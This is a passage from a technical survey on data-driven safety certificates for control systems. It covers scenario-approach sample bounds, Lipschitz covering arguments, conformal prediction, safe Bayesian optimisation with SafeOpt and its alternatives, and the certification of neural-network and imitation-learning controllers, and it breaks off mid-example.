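If the smallest μ is zero or negative, the conditions hold at every sample. The function h has to be convex in d, which it is when B is a weighted sum and the controller is fixed. The theorem, which Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008, states that if

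Σ (from i = 0 to v) of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N, then with confidence at least 1 − β the solution breaks its constraint on at most a share ε of states. A simpler condition is also sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + v + 1).

The number of weights matters because it limits how many samples can determine the solution. With no weights, the program only finds the largest value of h among the N samples. A new sample breaks the constraint only if its h is the largest of all N + 1. Each sample is equally likely to have the largest value, so the average probability of this is 1/(N + 1). With v weights and μ to choose, at most v + 1 samples determine the solution of a convex program, and removing any of the others does not change it. A new sample can break the constraint only if it is one of the samples that determine the solution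 for all N + 1, so the average probability is at most (v + 1)/(N + 1). The theorem turns this bound on the average into one that holds with high confidence for the data actually drawn.

For v = 10 and β = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is 13.8 and the bracket is 24.8. That requires 4,964 samples for a violation level of 1% and 49,632 for 0.1%. The exact sum requires only about 3,430 for the 1% level. Increasing the confidence by lowering β to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the 4,964 to only 6,806. Lowering the violation level adds far more samples, because the number required grows in proportion to 1/ε.

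The number of samples depends on the state dimension only through the number of weights. A general quadratic function of six states has 28 weights, and reaching the 1% level with that many requires 8,564 samples.

An engineer with enough data can avoid the scenario theorem by fitting B to some of the samples and testing it on fresh ones. If 1,375 fresh samples all satisfy the conditions, the simple zero-failure bound gives the same 1% at the same confidence, however the engineer found B. But if B fails the test, the engineer needs another set of fresh samples to test the corrected version. Fresh tests also suit neural networks, whose conditions are not convex in their parameters. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) instead makes the scenario theorem usable for neural networks by first training the network by any method and then adjusting some of its parameters with a linear program over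 randomly sampled states.

### One step or a whole run

When each sample is a single state and its successor, the violation level is a share of states, not of runs, as Kenanian and colleagues warned. A good controller can widen the gap between the two shares. The cruise controller from the first example shrinks the speed error by 10% per step, so speed errors that start between −5 and 5 metres per second all lie between −0.05 and 0.05 after 44 steps, which is 1% of the original range. A certificate with a violation level of 1% may be wrong in exactly that 1%, where every run ends up.

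Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2022), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, construct a system in which this happens. The state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step halves it, but if the state is at or below a small threshold λ, the step also adds one half, so the state jumps to about one half. If λ is 0.001 and the jump counts as a failure, an engineer who tests 500 random states for one step each has a 61% chance of seeing no jump. If none jumps, the 3/N rule limits the share of states that fail in one step to 0.6%. That limit is correct, because the true share is 0.1%, but every run still jumps within eleven steps.

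The theory's guarantees cover only new samples from the distribution that produced the old ones. The engineer chooses the distribution of a run's first state, but the dynamics produce the second state, which generally has a different distribution. Testing longer runs helps only up to the length tested. In the same example, 1.6% of runs jump within five steps, 26% within nine and all of them within eleven, so a low failure rate over five steps doesn't show that the rate over eleven is low.

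For one-step claims under random disturbances, each sample pairs a state with the disturbance that acted on it, and the theorem limits the share of pairs that fail. Wu and colleagues use Markov's inequality to convert this into a claim about states. If at most 0.05% of pairs fail, then at most 5% of states can have a failure probability above 1%, because 5% of 1% is 0.05%. With v = 10 and β = 10⁻⁶ again, this takes about 99,000 samples. The engineer needs to record only the state before and after each step, not the disturbance.

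The engineer can make a claim about whole trajectories by treating each one as a single sample. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) keeps the one-step barrier condition but weights each transition by the probability of starting on a trajectory that contains it. The violation level is then the probability of drawing an unsafe trajectory.

Rickard and colleagues sample whole trajectories and fit a neural network V as the certificate. Along each recorded trajectory, V must meet the weaker barrier condition, which lets it rise at each step but not by enough to reach an unsafe value before the trajectory ends. The training algorithm keeps a list of the trajectories it used to change the network's direction of improvement. Training on this list alone, called the *compression set*, would return the same network. The length of the list replaces v + 1 in the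 bound, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the network. The engineer learns the length only after training, and a shorter list gives a better bound.

A test of the method on a simulated system with two states used 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps and a β of 10⁻⁵. The 100,000 recorded transitions count as only 1,000 samples, because transitions from the same trajectory are not independent. The limit on the probability that a new trajectory breaks the safety certificate's conditions averaged 4.4%, and none of the fresh trajectories broke them. Counting failures directly, without a certificate, gave a tighter limit of 1.1% and took six seconds instead of two hours.

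The difference grew when Rickard and colleagues enlarged the unsafe set so that about 1.3% of trajectories entered it. The certificate's limit rose to 38.7%, while direct counting gave 3.8%. In these tests, counting failures was therefore the better choice for someone who wants only a failure rate. A certificate also provides a boundary between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and Rickard and colleagues hope to use that boundary to design controllers.

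### Beyond the length of the runs

For a deterministic system, sampled runs can sometimes support a claim about all later times. Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, start N runs at random states in the safe set and record when each one first leaves it, if it ever does. Let t* be the latest of these exit times. With confidence 1 − β, less than a fraction ε of the states in the safe set survive t* steps but leave later, provided N satisfies the zero-failure formula. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, 299 runs are enough.

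The argument works because, if more than 1% of starting states left after t*, at least one of the 299 runs would probably have done so, and t* would have been later. Its weakness is that the engineer must know which runs never leave, which no finite recording can show. Wang and Jungers stop a run when it has stayed inside for a long time and its state remains close to states it has already visited. They also assume that the system is asymptotically stable. A stopping rule can mislead because, as in the system with the jump, a run may look settled for a long time before it reaches a small set of bad states.

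With random disturbances, even a tiny risk per step compounds, so a guarantee for unlimited time needs more than a low risk at each step. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a smaller set that no disturbance within a known bounded range can push the system out of. The result assumes continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and independent disturbances that can come arbitrarily close to any value in that range.

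The method therefore has two stages. The first computes such a set from the equations of motion and the range of disturbances, without using any samples. The second uses sampled disturbances to bound the probability that the system fails to reach this set safely within a fixed number of steps. Once in the set, the system stays safe permanently. "PAC" stands for *probably approximately correct*, the learning theory term for a guarantee with both a confidence and a violation level. The samples make up only for not knowing the distribution of the disturbances. The permanent guarantee depends on the first stage, which requires knowing f, so an engineer who has only trajectories cannot use the method.

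### A claim with no exceptions

A violation level allows exceptions, and removing them requires a Lipschitz constant. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) notes that earlier scenario methods for stochastic systems all needed constants of this kind to be known in advance.

Let g(x) = B(f(x, π(x))) − B(x) be the change in the barrier over one step, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for g, so that g changes by at most L times the distance between two states. Suppose the engineer records transitions from a grid of states such that every state in the region lies within a distance r, the *covering radius*, of some grid point. Suppose also that B falls by at least m at every grid point. For any state x, with nearest grid point xᵢ,

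g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + L · |x − xᵢ| ≤ −m + L · r.

If the margin m is at least L · r, then g(x) is never positive and the barrier condition holds everywhere. The argument involves no probability, provided that L is valid.

B cannot fall by a fixed margin at every step of a run that stays in a closed and bounded region forever, because B is continuous and so has a lowest value there. At an equilibrium, it does not fall at all. A weaker barrier condition lets B rise by up to c per step, but if the region contains an equilibrium, c must be at least L · r. With L = 1, r = 0.05 and a difference of 1 between the unsafe and starting levels, the guarantee covers fewer than 20 steps, or under two seconds of driving. The control-barrier version avoids this time limit because its condition has slack wherever B is well above zero.

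*Data-Driven Synthesis of Safety Controllers via Multiple Control Barrier Certificates* (Nejati and Zamani, 2023) applies the covering argument to a simulated jet-engine compressor with two states. Nejati and Zamani try 21 inputs at each of 40,000 grid points, for a total of 840,000 one-step experiments, with a covering radius r of 0.01. A single polynomial did not satisfy the conditions, so they split the region in half and fitted one polynomial to each half. They report a margin of 0.0126 and estimate L from the data as 0.93. The check passes because L · r is 0.0093, which is 0.0033 below the margin.

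However, the published polynomials do not have this margin. At the state (−0.1, 0), the barrier's value is just under 0.4000. The next state stays in the same half whatever the input, and the barrier is at least 0.399 throughout that half, so it can fall by less than 0.001, not by 0.0126. The example shows how to carry out the check but does not establish that the compressor is safe. The estimate of L is a separate weakness, because it is guaranteed to be right only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

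The covering argument needs many more sample points as the number of state variables, n, grows. In a grid of n-dimensional cubes with side s, each corner is s√n/2 from the centre of its cube. Covering a cube of side 1 with balls of radius r therefore takes √n/(2r) points along each axis, rounded up. For r = 0.05, two state variables require 15 points per axis, or 225 in all. Six require 25 per axis, or about 244 million in all, and halving the radius would multiply this total by roughly 64.

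Random samples can replace the grid, but more of them are needed. If g exceeded its largest permitted value at the samples by more than L · r at some state, it would exceed that value throughout the ball of radius r around that state. The scenario theorem rules this out if it limits the violating share to less than the smallest volume such a ball can have inside the state space. In a cube, this volume is smallest when the ball is centred on a corner, because most of the ball then lies outside. The table shows the number of samples for r = 0.05, with v = 10 and β = 10⁻⁶ for the random ones.

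| Number of states | Grid, no exceptions | Random samples, no exceptions | Random samples, at most 1% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 25,000 | 4,964 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 26 million | 4,964 |
| 6 | 244 million | 39 billion | 4,964 |

Rickard and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one based on random samples and a Lipschitz constant. For a simulated motor with two states, the Lipschitz method needed 257,149 samples to certify every trajectory with 99% confidence. At the same confidence, their own method used 1,000 trajectories to limit the failure rate to 1%. For a system with four states, even 10¹⁹ samples gave the Lipschitz method a guaranteed confidence of only 10⁻³⁰, effectively zero, while their method still limited the failure rate to about 2% with 1,000 trajectories. The sample counts are not directly comparable because the two methods prove different things, but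 they show that certifying every trajectory with the Lipschitz method becomes impractical well before the number of states is large by engineering standards.

### Predicting the next run

*Conformal prediction* puts an error limit around the output of any predictor, without using a certificate or a Lipschitz constant. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its uses in control. In the *split* version, the engineer divides the recorded runs into two groups. The engineer uses the first group to build a predictor of the trajectory, by any method, and the second group, of K calibration runs, to measure how wrong the predictor is.

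Each calibration run gets a single score R, for example the largest prediction error at any step of the run. The engineer sorts the K scores and takes C to be the p-th smallest, where p is (K + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The coverage guarantee for the score R₀ of a new run is

P(R₀ ≤ C) ≥ 1 − ε.

The score is the largest error over the whole run, so with probability at least 1 − ε, the new trajectory stays within C of its prediction at every step.

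Suppose the cruise controller predicts the position of the car in front over the next ten seconds, and the engineer has 99 calibration runs. For ε = 5%, C is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If C is 1.5 metres and the controller plans to keep an extra 1.5 metres of gap, there is at least a 95% chance that the prediction error will stay within that margin for the full ten seconds. The guarantee still holds if the predictor is poor, but C will be larger, perhaps too large for the controller to find any acceptable plan.

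The proof assumes only that the K + 1 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1, leaving ties aside. It is at most C exactly when it ranks among the p smallest, which has probability p/(K + 1). The choice of p makes this probability at least 1 − ε.

Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive steps of one run usually are not. For example, if an error shrinks by 10% per step, the first error is always the largest, so reordering the steps would produce a sequence that never occurs. Each run therefore supplies only one score. Exchangeability also fails under any shift between calibration and use. Such a shift occurs if the driver in front reacts to the car behind, because a new controller then changes the behaviour that the calibration runs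 recorded.

The method needs at least (1 − ε)/ε calibration runs, since otherwise p is larger than K and C is infinite. That is 19 runs for ε = 5% and 999,999 for one in a million, about a third of what the zero-failure bound requires. The method needs fewer runs because its coverage guarantee is weaker, with a probability that averages over the calibration runs as well as the new one. With 19 runs, C is the largest score, and a new run's score exceeds it with an average probability of 5%. But for 38% of the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, the actual probability is above 5%.

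An engineer who wants 95% confidence in the limit actually computed needs 59 runs if C is again the largest score, the same number the zero-failure bound requires. Lindemann and colleagues also describe a simple correction that raises the level 1 − ε by √(ln(1/β)/(2K)) before choosing C. It gives the same type of guarantee but is much looser, and with β = 5% it needs about 640 runs to make C finite.

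In a demonstration of the method, a simulated robot must come within 0.6 units of two locations at set times, with a probability of at least 95%. The robot knows its own dynamics but can locate the two targets only through noisy sensors with an unknown error distribution. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and the planner aims to pass within 0.6 − C of the measured locations. In 500 repetitions at each sample size, the sensor error stayed within C 96.3% of the time with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Chance would explain a result as far below 95% as 94.7% in 500 repetitions.

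### What the samples cost

All these methods assume that the engineer can collect any sample the method needs. For a one-step certificate, that means putting the system into thousands of random states, including some close to the unsafe set, and running it for one step from each. The car would have to start one sample at 38 metres per second with a gap of 70 metres, and the next, a moment later, at 12 metres per second with a gap of 25 metres. A single long drive passes through many states, but its transitions are not independent, and Coppola and colleagues point out that an engineer may have to discard large parts of each trajectory to get independent samples. Some of Wu and colleagues' methods also require many runs from exactly the same state, each with a new disturbance.

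Sampling on a grid does not require independent samples, but it requires even more resets. With six state variables, the 244 million transitions would take 283 days at a tenth of a second each, not counting the time to set up each one.

Engineers who know the structure of the system can avoid most of this. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, review guarantees for linear systems that use dependent data from a single run. For the system x⁺ = ax + w, with a between −1 and 1 and Gaussian noise of variance 1, least squares estimates a to within an error e with probability 1 − β after a number of steps proportional to

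((1 − a²)/e²) · ln(1/β),

once the run exceeds a minimum length. Every step of the run helps, because the same unknown number a governs all of them. When the structure is unknown, a transition at one speed carries no such information about another.

Runs from ordinary operation are easier to collect, and the statistical theorems hold for any distribution of starting states as long as future runs come from the same one. A fleet of cars could supply thousands of drives a day, but drives on the same morning share the weather and traffic, so a thousand of them may contain much less information than a thousand independent runs. These drives also come from the controller already in use, while the engineer usually wants to certify a new one.

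These methods need so many trajectories that they mainly suit simulators, where running three million drives of 100 seconds is practical. If none of the drives fails, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the simulated car fails in at most one drive in a million.

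## Which assumptions can the data test?

An engineer can use the log to test some of the assumptions behind a certificate, though these tests range from conclusive to almost uninformative.

| Assumption | What the engineer can learn from the log | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rank condition, with all states measured | Whether it holds | Nothing |
| Linear dynamics, or a complete list of functions | That it is false, if no system of the class fits | Behaviour at unrecorded states |
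| Noise bound | That it is too low, if no system fits | Whether larger disturbances occurred or will occur |
| Monotone dynamics | That it is false, if two ordered states have next states in the wrong order | The order at all other pairs |
| Lipschitz constant | A lower limit, from the steepest recorded slope | Any upper limit |
| Kernel norm (defined below) | A lower limit, from the smoothest function that fits | Any upper limit |
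| Complete state | That something is missing, if the same state and input lead to clearly different next states | Quantities that never varied in the log |
| Fixed law of motion | That it changed during the recording | Whether it will change later |

The rank condition is the only assumption that an engineer can fully check, because it depends only on the recorded data. The others also cover states, disturbances or times that are not in the log, so no amount of data can confirm them, though a single transition can refute them. All these tests are valid only if nobody has altered the log.

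Even a refutation can be ambiguous, because the engineer is testing several assumptions at once. In the earlier example of a missing cubic term, an experiment from a state of 0.5 contradicted the combination of a linear model and a noise bound of 0.001. If the engineer raises the bound to 0.02, the linear model fits all four experiments again with a = 1.41. The controller u = −x then passes for every starting state, although the real system diverges from a start of 1. Repeating the experiment at 0.5 would help, because a missing term causes the same error every time, unlike random noise.

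The last two rows depend mostly on knowledge from outside the log. Suppose an engineer records the cruise-control car only on level roads. A 5% gradient adds a force of about 800 newtons, enough to change the speed by 0.05 metres per second at every step, but the log contains no data on this effect because the gradient was always zero. The engineer has to know from another source that the car may also drive on hills. Similarly, a log from last month contains no information about next month's tyres.

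### Slopes give only a lower limit

A Lipschitz constant must hold everywhere, but an engineer can compute slopes only between recorded points. In the example with the cubic term, the closed loop 0.2x + x³ has a true constant of 0.95 for states between −0.5 and 0.5. With records at every multiple of 0.1, the steepest slope between two records is 0.81. Records at every multiple of 0.01 raise it to about 0.935. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) describes this kind of estimate as the smallest constant consistent with the data, and proves that it converges to the true constant only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

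Noise weakens the limit. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) subtracts twice the noise bound from the difference between two outputs before dividing by the distance. If the recorded next states could be off by up to 0.01, the estimate falls from 0.81 to 0.61, even if the readings are exact.

Statistical methods can raise the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method that draws many batches of random pairs from the log, finds the steepest slope in each batch, fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and takes the distribution's upper end as the constant. The fit extrapolates from recorded slopes, so a narrow steep region between the records does not affect it. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*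 (2026) gives the general reason: the constant is a maximum over the whole space, so partial samples support a lower confidence bound but not an upper one. A covering argument that relies on an underestimate can therefore certify an unsafe controller.

### Tuning a controller without breaking the machine

The best-documented dispute over an assumption of this kind concerns controllers that engineers tune on real machines. The controller has a few adjustable settings, such as feedback gains, and engineers try a setting by running the machine and scoring the result. *Bayesian optimisation* keeps the number of trials low by fitting a statistical model to the earlier scores and using it to choose the next trial. *Safe* Bayesian optimisation also requires every trial to score at least a threshold h, because a worse setting could damage the machine. It starts from at least one setting known to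 be safe. The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Researchers have since applied it and its variants to quadrotors, walking robots and deep brain stimulation.

The statistical model is a *Gaussian process*. For every setting x it gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near settings already tried and larger elsewhere. SafeOpt uses the range μ(x) ± βσ(x), together with a Lipschitz constant, to decide which settings are safe. The safety proof needs a β large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true score lies in this range at every setting and after every trial. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend the formula

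β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, and K is a matrix computed from the settings tried so far. An engineer who knows R can compute the second term. The first term, ‖f‖, is the norm of the unknown score function f in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*.

The *kernel* k(x, x′) is a measure of similarity between two settings, which the engineer chooses. It is usually a smooth bump with a height of 1 at x = x′ that falls towards 0 as the two settings move apart. The space consists of the functions that can be built by adding such bumps with different centres and weights, f(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), along with the limits of such sums. The norm is given by

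‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and it is large for functions that reach high values or change quickly.

For example, suppose two settings are so similar that k = 0.9. A function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.03. A function that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second must have a norm of at least 4.47, and if it uses only bumps centred at these two settings, their weights must be 10 and −10. Exact measurements of 1 and −1 therefore give a lower bound of 4.47 on the norm but no upper bound, because the function may change even faster somewhere else.

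### What happens when the norm is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers have no way to supply an upper limit on this norm. In *Contributions to Kernel Methods in Systems and Control*, Fiedler (2025) reviews the many formulas for the norm, including one that expresses it as a kind of energy that penalises high frequencies, and finds none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number, except in trivial cases. Most other uses of kernels do not require this number. A support vector machine, a standard kernel method for classification, learns more slowly if the norm is large but works without a limit on it. SafeOpt needs the limit before its first trial and has no tuning phase in which engineers could discover that it was wrong.

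Most users have replaced the formula with a constant, such as β = 2 or 3. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt that used a valid bound. To see whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the function left the predicted range at one or more inputs for 27% of the data sets on average, though the rate varied greatly between functions. The data covered only inputs from 0 to 1, while the check ran from −2 to 2, so some of the violations may lie far from any data.

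The more informative experiment ran the whole algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. The table also includes Fiedler and colleagues' proposed alternative, which does not use the norm for safety. The final score is given as a share of the distance from the threshold to the best possible score.

| Version | Runs that could not start exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final score |
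|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Norm set to 10 (true) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Lipschitz-only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 tried an unsafe setting, as did 1,338 of the runs with the norm set to 2.5. The formula used δ = 1%, which allows about 100 such runs. Averaged over all the functions, the wrong norm caused violations in fewer than 1% of runs, which is below δ, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. An engineer with one machine has only one function, and it may be the worst one.

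Deliberately guessing high does not solve the problem either. When the guess was twice the true norm, two thirds of the runs could not explore at all. An engineer with no intuition for the norm also cannot tell whether a guess of 20 is cautious or reckless.

### A slope in place of a norm

The alternative, *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation* or LoSBO, separates safety from learning. It needs a Lipschitz constant L for the score and a hard limit E on the measurement noise. After a trial at x′ with a measured score y, it adds to the safe set every setting x for which

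y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.

This holds because the true score at x′ is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance between x′ and x. If the threshold is 0, y is 1, E is 0.1 and L is 3, every setting within 0.3 of x′ is safe. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad β or kernel can now only waste trials. But LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee that it will eventually explore everything it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly in some cases, although they found none in their experiments.

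LoSBO requires less knowledge of the function than SafeOpt. Both need a Lipschitz constant, which limits the function's slope, but SafeOpt also needs a limit on the norm. A limit on the norm implies a limit on the slope, which is about 71 for a norm of 10 and the bell-shaped kernel in the experiments, whose length scale is 0.14. The reverse is not true, because |x| never has a slope steeper than 1 but has an infinite norm for this kernel, due to its corner at zero. However, LoSBO requires more knowledge of the noise, because it needs a hard limit and Gaussian noise has none.

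The experiments do not show whether L is any easier to know. Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function by finding its steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. The absence of unsafe runs confirms the proof, but no engineer could compute L this way for a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L from trials would not solve this, because those trials would already have to be safe. If L is 4.5 rather than 3, the score at a distance of 0.3 in the example could be as low as −0.45.

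Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. This is feasible for a single step of the car. The effect of the force on the speed is 0.1 divided by the mass, so an engineer who knows that the car weighs at least 1,500 kilograms can bound that slope by 0.000067 metres per second per newton. The slope of a score that depends on a whole run is much harder to bound. Suppose the setting is the number a in x⁺ = ax, and the score is minus the size of the state after 100 steps from a start of 1. The steepness of the score is about 0.003 at a = 0.9, 100 at a = 1 and 7 billion at a = 1.2. The right L therefore depends on how far into the unstable range it has to hold, and the engineer may be running the experiment because nobody knows where that range begins.

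### Estimating the norm from data

Abdullah Tokmak and colleagues accept the criticism of SafeOpt but don't replace the norm with a Lipschitz constant, because they consider the constant about as hard to estimate. They instead estimate an upper bound on the norm from the trials.

The first version, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), generates thousands of random functions with known norms that match the measured scores to within the noise. It averages their norms and adds a margin for sampling error to get the required estimate. In three examples with a true norm of 1, this estimate fell from 5.71 with 5 measurements to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The guarantee assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially if the true norm is very large and there are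 few measurements.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) replace the average with the scenario approach. From the norms of 1,000 random functions, they discard roughly the largest 8% and use the largest that remains. With 99% confidence, there is a 90% probability that this number is at least as large as the true norm. Combined with δ = 1%, this guarantees that a whole run stays safe with a probability of at least 89%. That is much weaker than the 99% that Fiedler and colleagues required of SafeOpt, though a user could choose stricter settings.

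This guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. But the engineer has only one machine, with one fixed function, and the random functions come from a recipe that Tokmak and colleagues chose. Each random function is a sum of 500 bumps with random weights between −1 and 1. Its norm could reach 500, but is typically about 13 before any measurements constrain it. If the true function's norm were 50, almost none of the random functions would have a norm close to it, and a few smooth-looking measurements would not reveal the problem. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they never have access to the distribution that the true function comes from, and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. They reply that SafeOpt's fixed limit is also a prior belief, and that it never improves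 as data arrive.

In tests on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice, far less often than the guarantee allows. These were favourable cases, since they were also sums of bumps and their norms, between 1 and 10, were mostly below what the recipe typically produces. Tokmak and colleagues then trained controllers by reinforcement learning in six simulators, including a lunar lander and a four-legged "ant", and changed the simulated environments, for example by adding wind. Their algorithm improved the controller in all six, without an unsafe trial, by adding a constant correction to its actions. SafeOpt with a small norm often violated the threshold, which for the lander could mean a crash. With a large norm, it mostly explored too little or stopped early.

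Both versions also tuned two controller gains on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances upright on a rotating arm. The 2024 version reports one run of 15 trials and the 2025 version one run of 30, and all the trials were safe. These runs show that the method can run on hardware, but they are weak evidence for the guarantee, because a method that fails in one run out of ten would still complete two runs without a failure 81% of the time.

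The 2025 algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the trials, which may explain part of this success. Scores tend to change fastest where the machine becomes unstable, so a norm for the whole space can be larger than necessary for the safe part. Local Lipschitz constants would have the same advantage, so this change has little to do with the dispute.

Members of both groups have since collaborated on *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026), which estimates the norm by extrapolation. The smoothest function through the data always has a norm no larger than the true function's. As the samples become denser, its norm rises towards the true value at a rate that depends on how smooth the true function is. For example, if the squared norm is 80, then 90, then 95 as the spacing halves each time, the pattern suggests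 a limit of 100 and so a norm of 10. The method needs noise-free measurements that are safe to take anywhere, and a function smoother than the kernel requires. It suits an engineer who is approximating a slow controller on a computer and can evaluate it freely, but not one who is tuning an unfamiliar machine. Because the method extrapolates, it can still miss a narrow bump between the samples.

### Assumptions an engineer can defend

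*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most applications still set β to a constant, and notes that finding a Lipschitz constant "is not trivial" either. New methods such as *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assume that the norm, or a limit on it, is known.

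Neither side can obtain its constant from data alone, so the choice depends on which constant an engineer can justify by other means. Fiedler and colleagues have the better argument. They propose that a safety guarantee should use only assumptions with a clear meaning for the people who rely on it. A Lipschitz constant is a rate of change, so an engineer can compare it with a mass, a motor's maximum torque or a simulation, and a colleague can dispute it. An engineer has no such comparison for a norm of 10. The same standard applies to the other assumptions in the table. A limit on gusts taken from weather records is easier to defend than one that an engineer lowered until the software returned a controller, and a list of functions derived from the equations of motion is easier to defend than one that only fits the log.

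Assumptions that fail this standard, like the Gaussian process in LoSBO, can still be useful if safety does not depend on them. If an engineer cannot defend any limit, tuning with β = 2 may still work well, but the engineer should expect occasional failures and use the method only where the machine can survive them.

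## How are neural-network controllers certified?

The controllers in the earlier proofs were mostly short formulas, such as a gain multiplied by the state. Engineers often train neural networks instead, because a network can steer a robot from camera images or laser readings, and nobody can write down a formula for that. A network passes its inputs through several layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function such as tanh.

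Neural-network controllers are hard to certify even when the system is simple. With a linear gain, the search for a Lyapunov function becomes a linear matrix inequality, which standard software solves reliably. For a network, the same condition is not convex in the weights, so training can settle on weights that violate it even when other weights would satisfy it. The condition also has to hold at every state, but training uses only finitely many states.

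These problems are manageable if the engineer knows the equations of motion. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies controllers that act on an imperfect estimate of the state, such as one computed from camera images. At each state, the method bounds the outputs the controller could produce for any estimate within a known distance of the true state. It then computes all the states from which outputs in that range could lead to failure under the worst disturbance. The paper's examples are a taxiing aircraft and a rover steered by a neural network. But the second computation uses f at every state, so an engineer who has only a log cannot carry it out.

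### What training leaves unproved

A table by Schoellig and colleagues compares the guarantees of the main families of methods. For linear matrix inequalities built from data, it lists stability and a computable region from which the system converges. For *model-free reinforcement learning*, which improves a controller by trial and error to earn a higher reward, the entry is "none intrinsic". The designer can penalize collisions, and the trained network may avoid them in every test, but the algorithm gives no bound for states it has not tried. For model-based reinforcement learning, which also learns a model of the dynamics, the table lists safety, but this comes from additions such as Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and safety filters.

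*Imitation learning* trains a network to copy an expert's recorded actions. It looks more promising, because the expert may be a controller that already has a certificate. A certified expert does help if its closed loop forgets disturbances quickly. In the usual definition, any two trajectories of such a system satisfy

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ Cρ^(t−1)‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C · Σ (from s = 1 to t − 1) of ρ^(t−1−s)‖u(s) − u′(s)‖,

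where C is at least 1 and ρ is between 0 and 1. For the expert's closed loop, u and u′ are disturbances added to the expert's actions. If the imitator's action is within ε of the expert's at every state it visits, its trajectory stays within Cε/(1 − ρ) of the expert's. With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that distance is 0.2, and a safety margin of 0.2 would cover it. The difficulty is that training measures the error only at states that the expert visited.

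### How a safe expert can have an unsafe imitator

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this gap can be disastrous even when the system and the expert are both well behaved. Their argument uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. The following pair, with state (y, z) and inputs u₁ and u₂, has the properties they need:

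y⁺ = ay + z + u₁

z⁺ = −0.5y + u₂

Here a is either 1.2 or −1.2, and both systems converge to zero without any input. The expert knows a and applies u₁ = −ay − z and u₂ = 0.5z. This gives y⁺ = 0 and z⁺ = −0.5y + 0.5z, so the closed loop is also stable.

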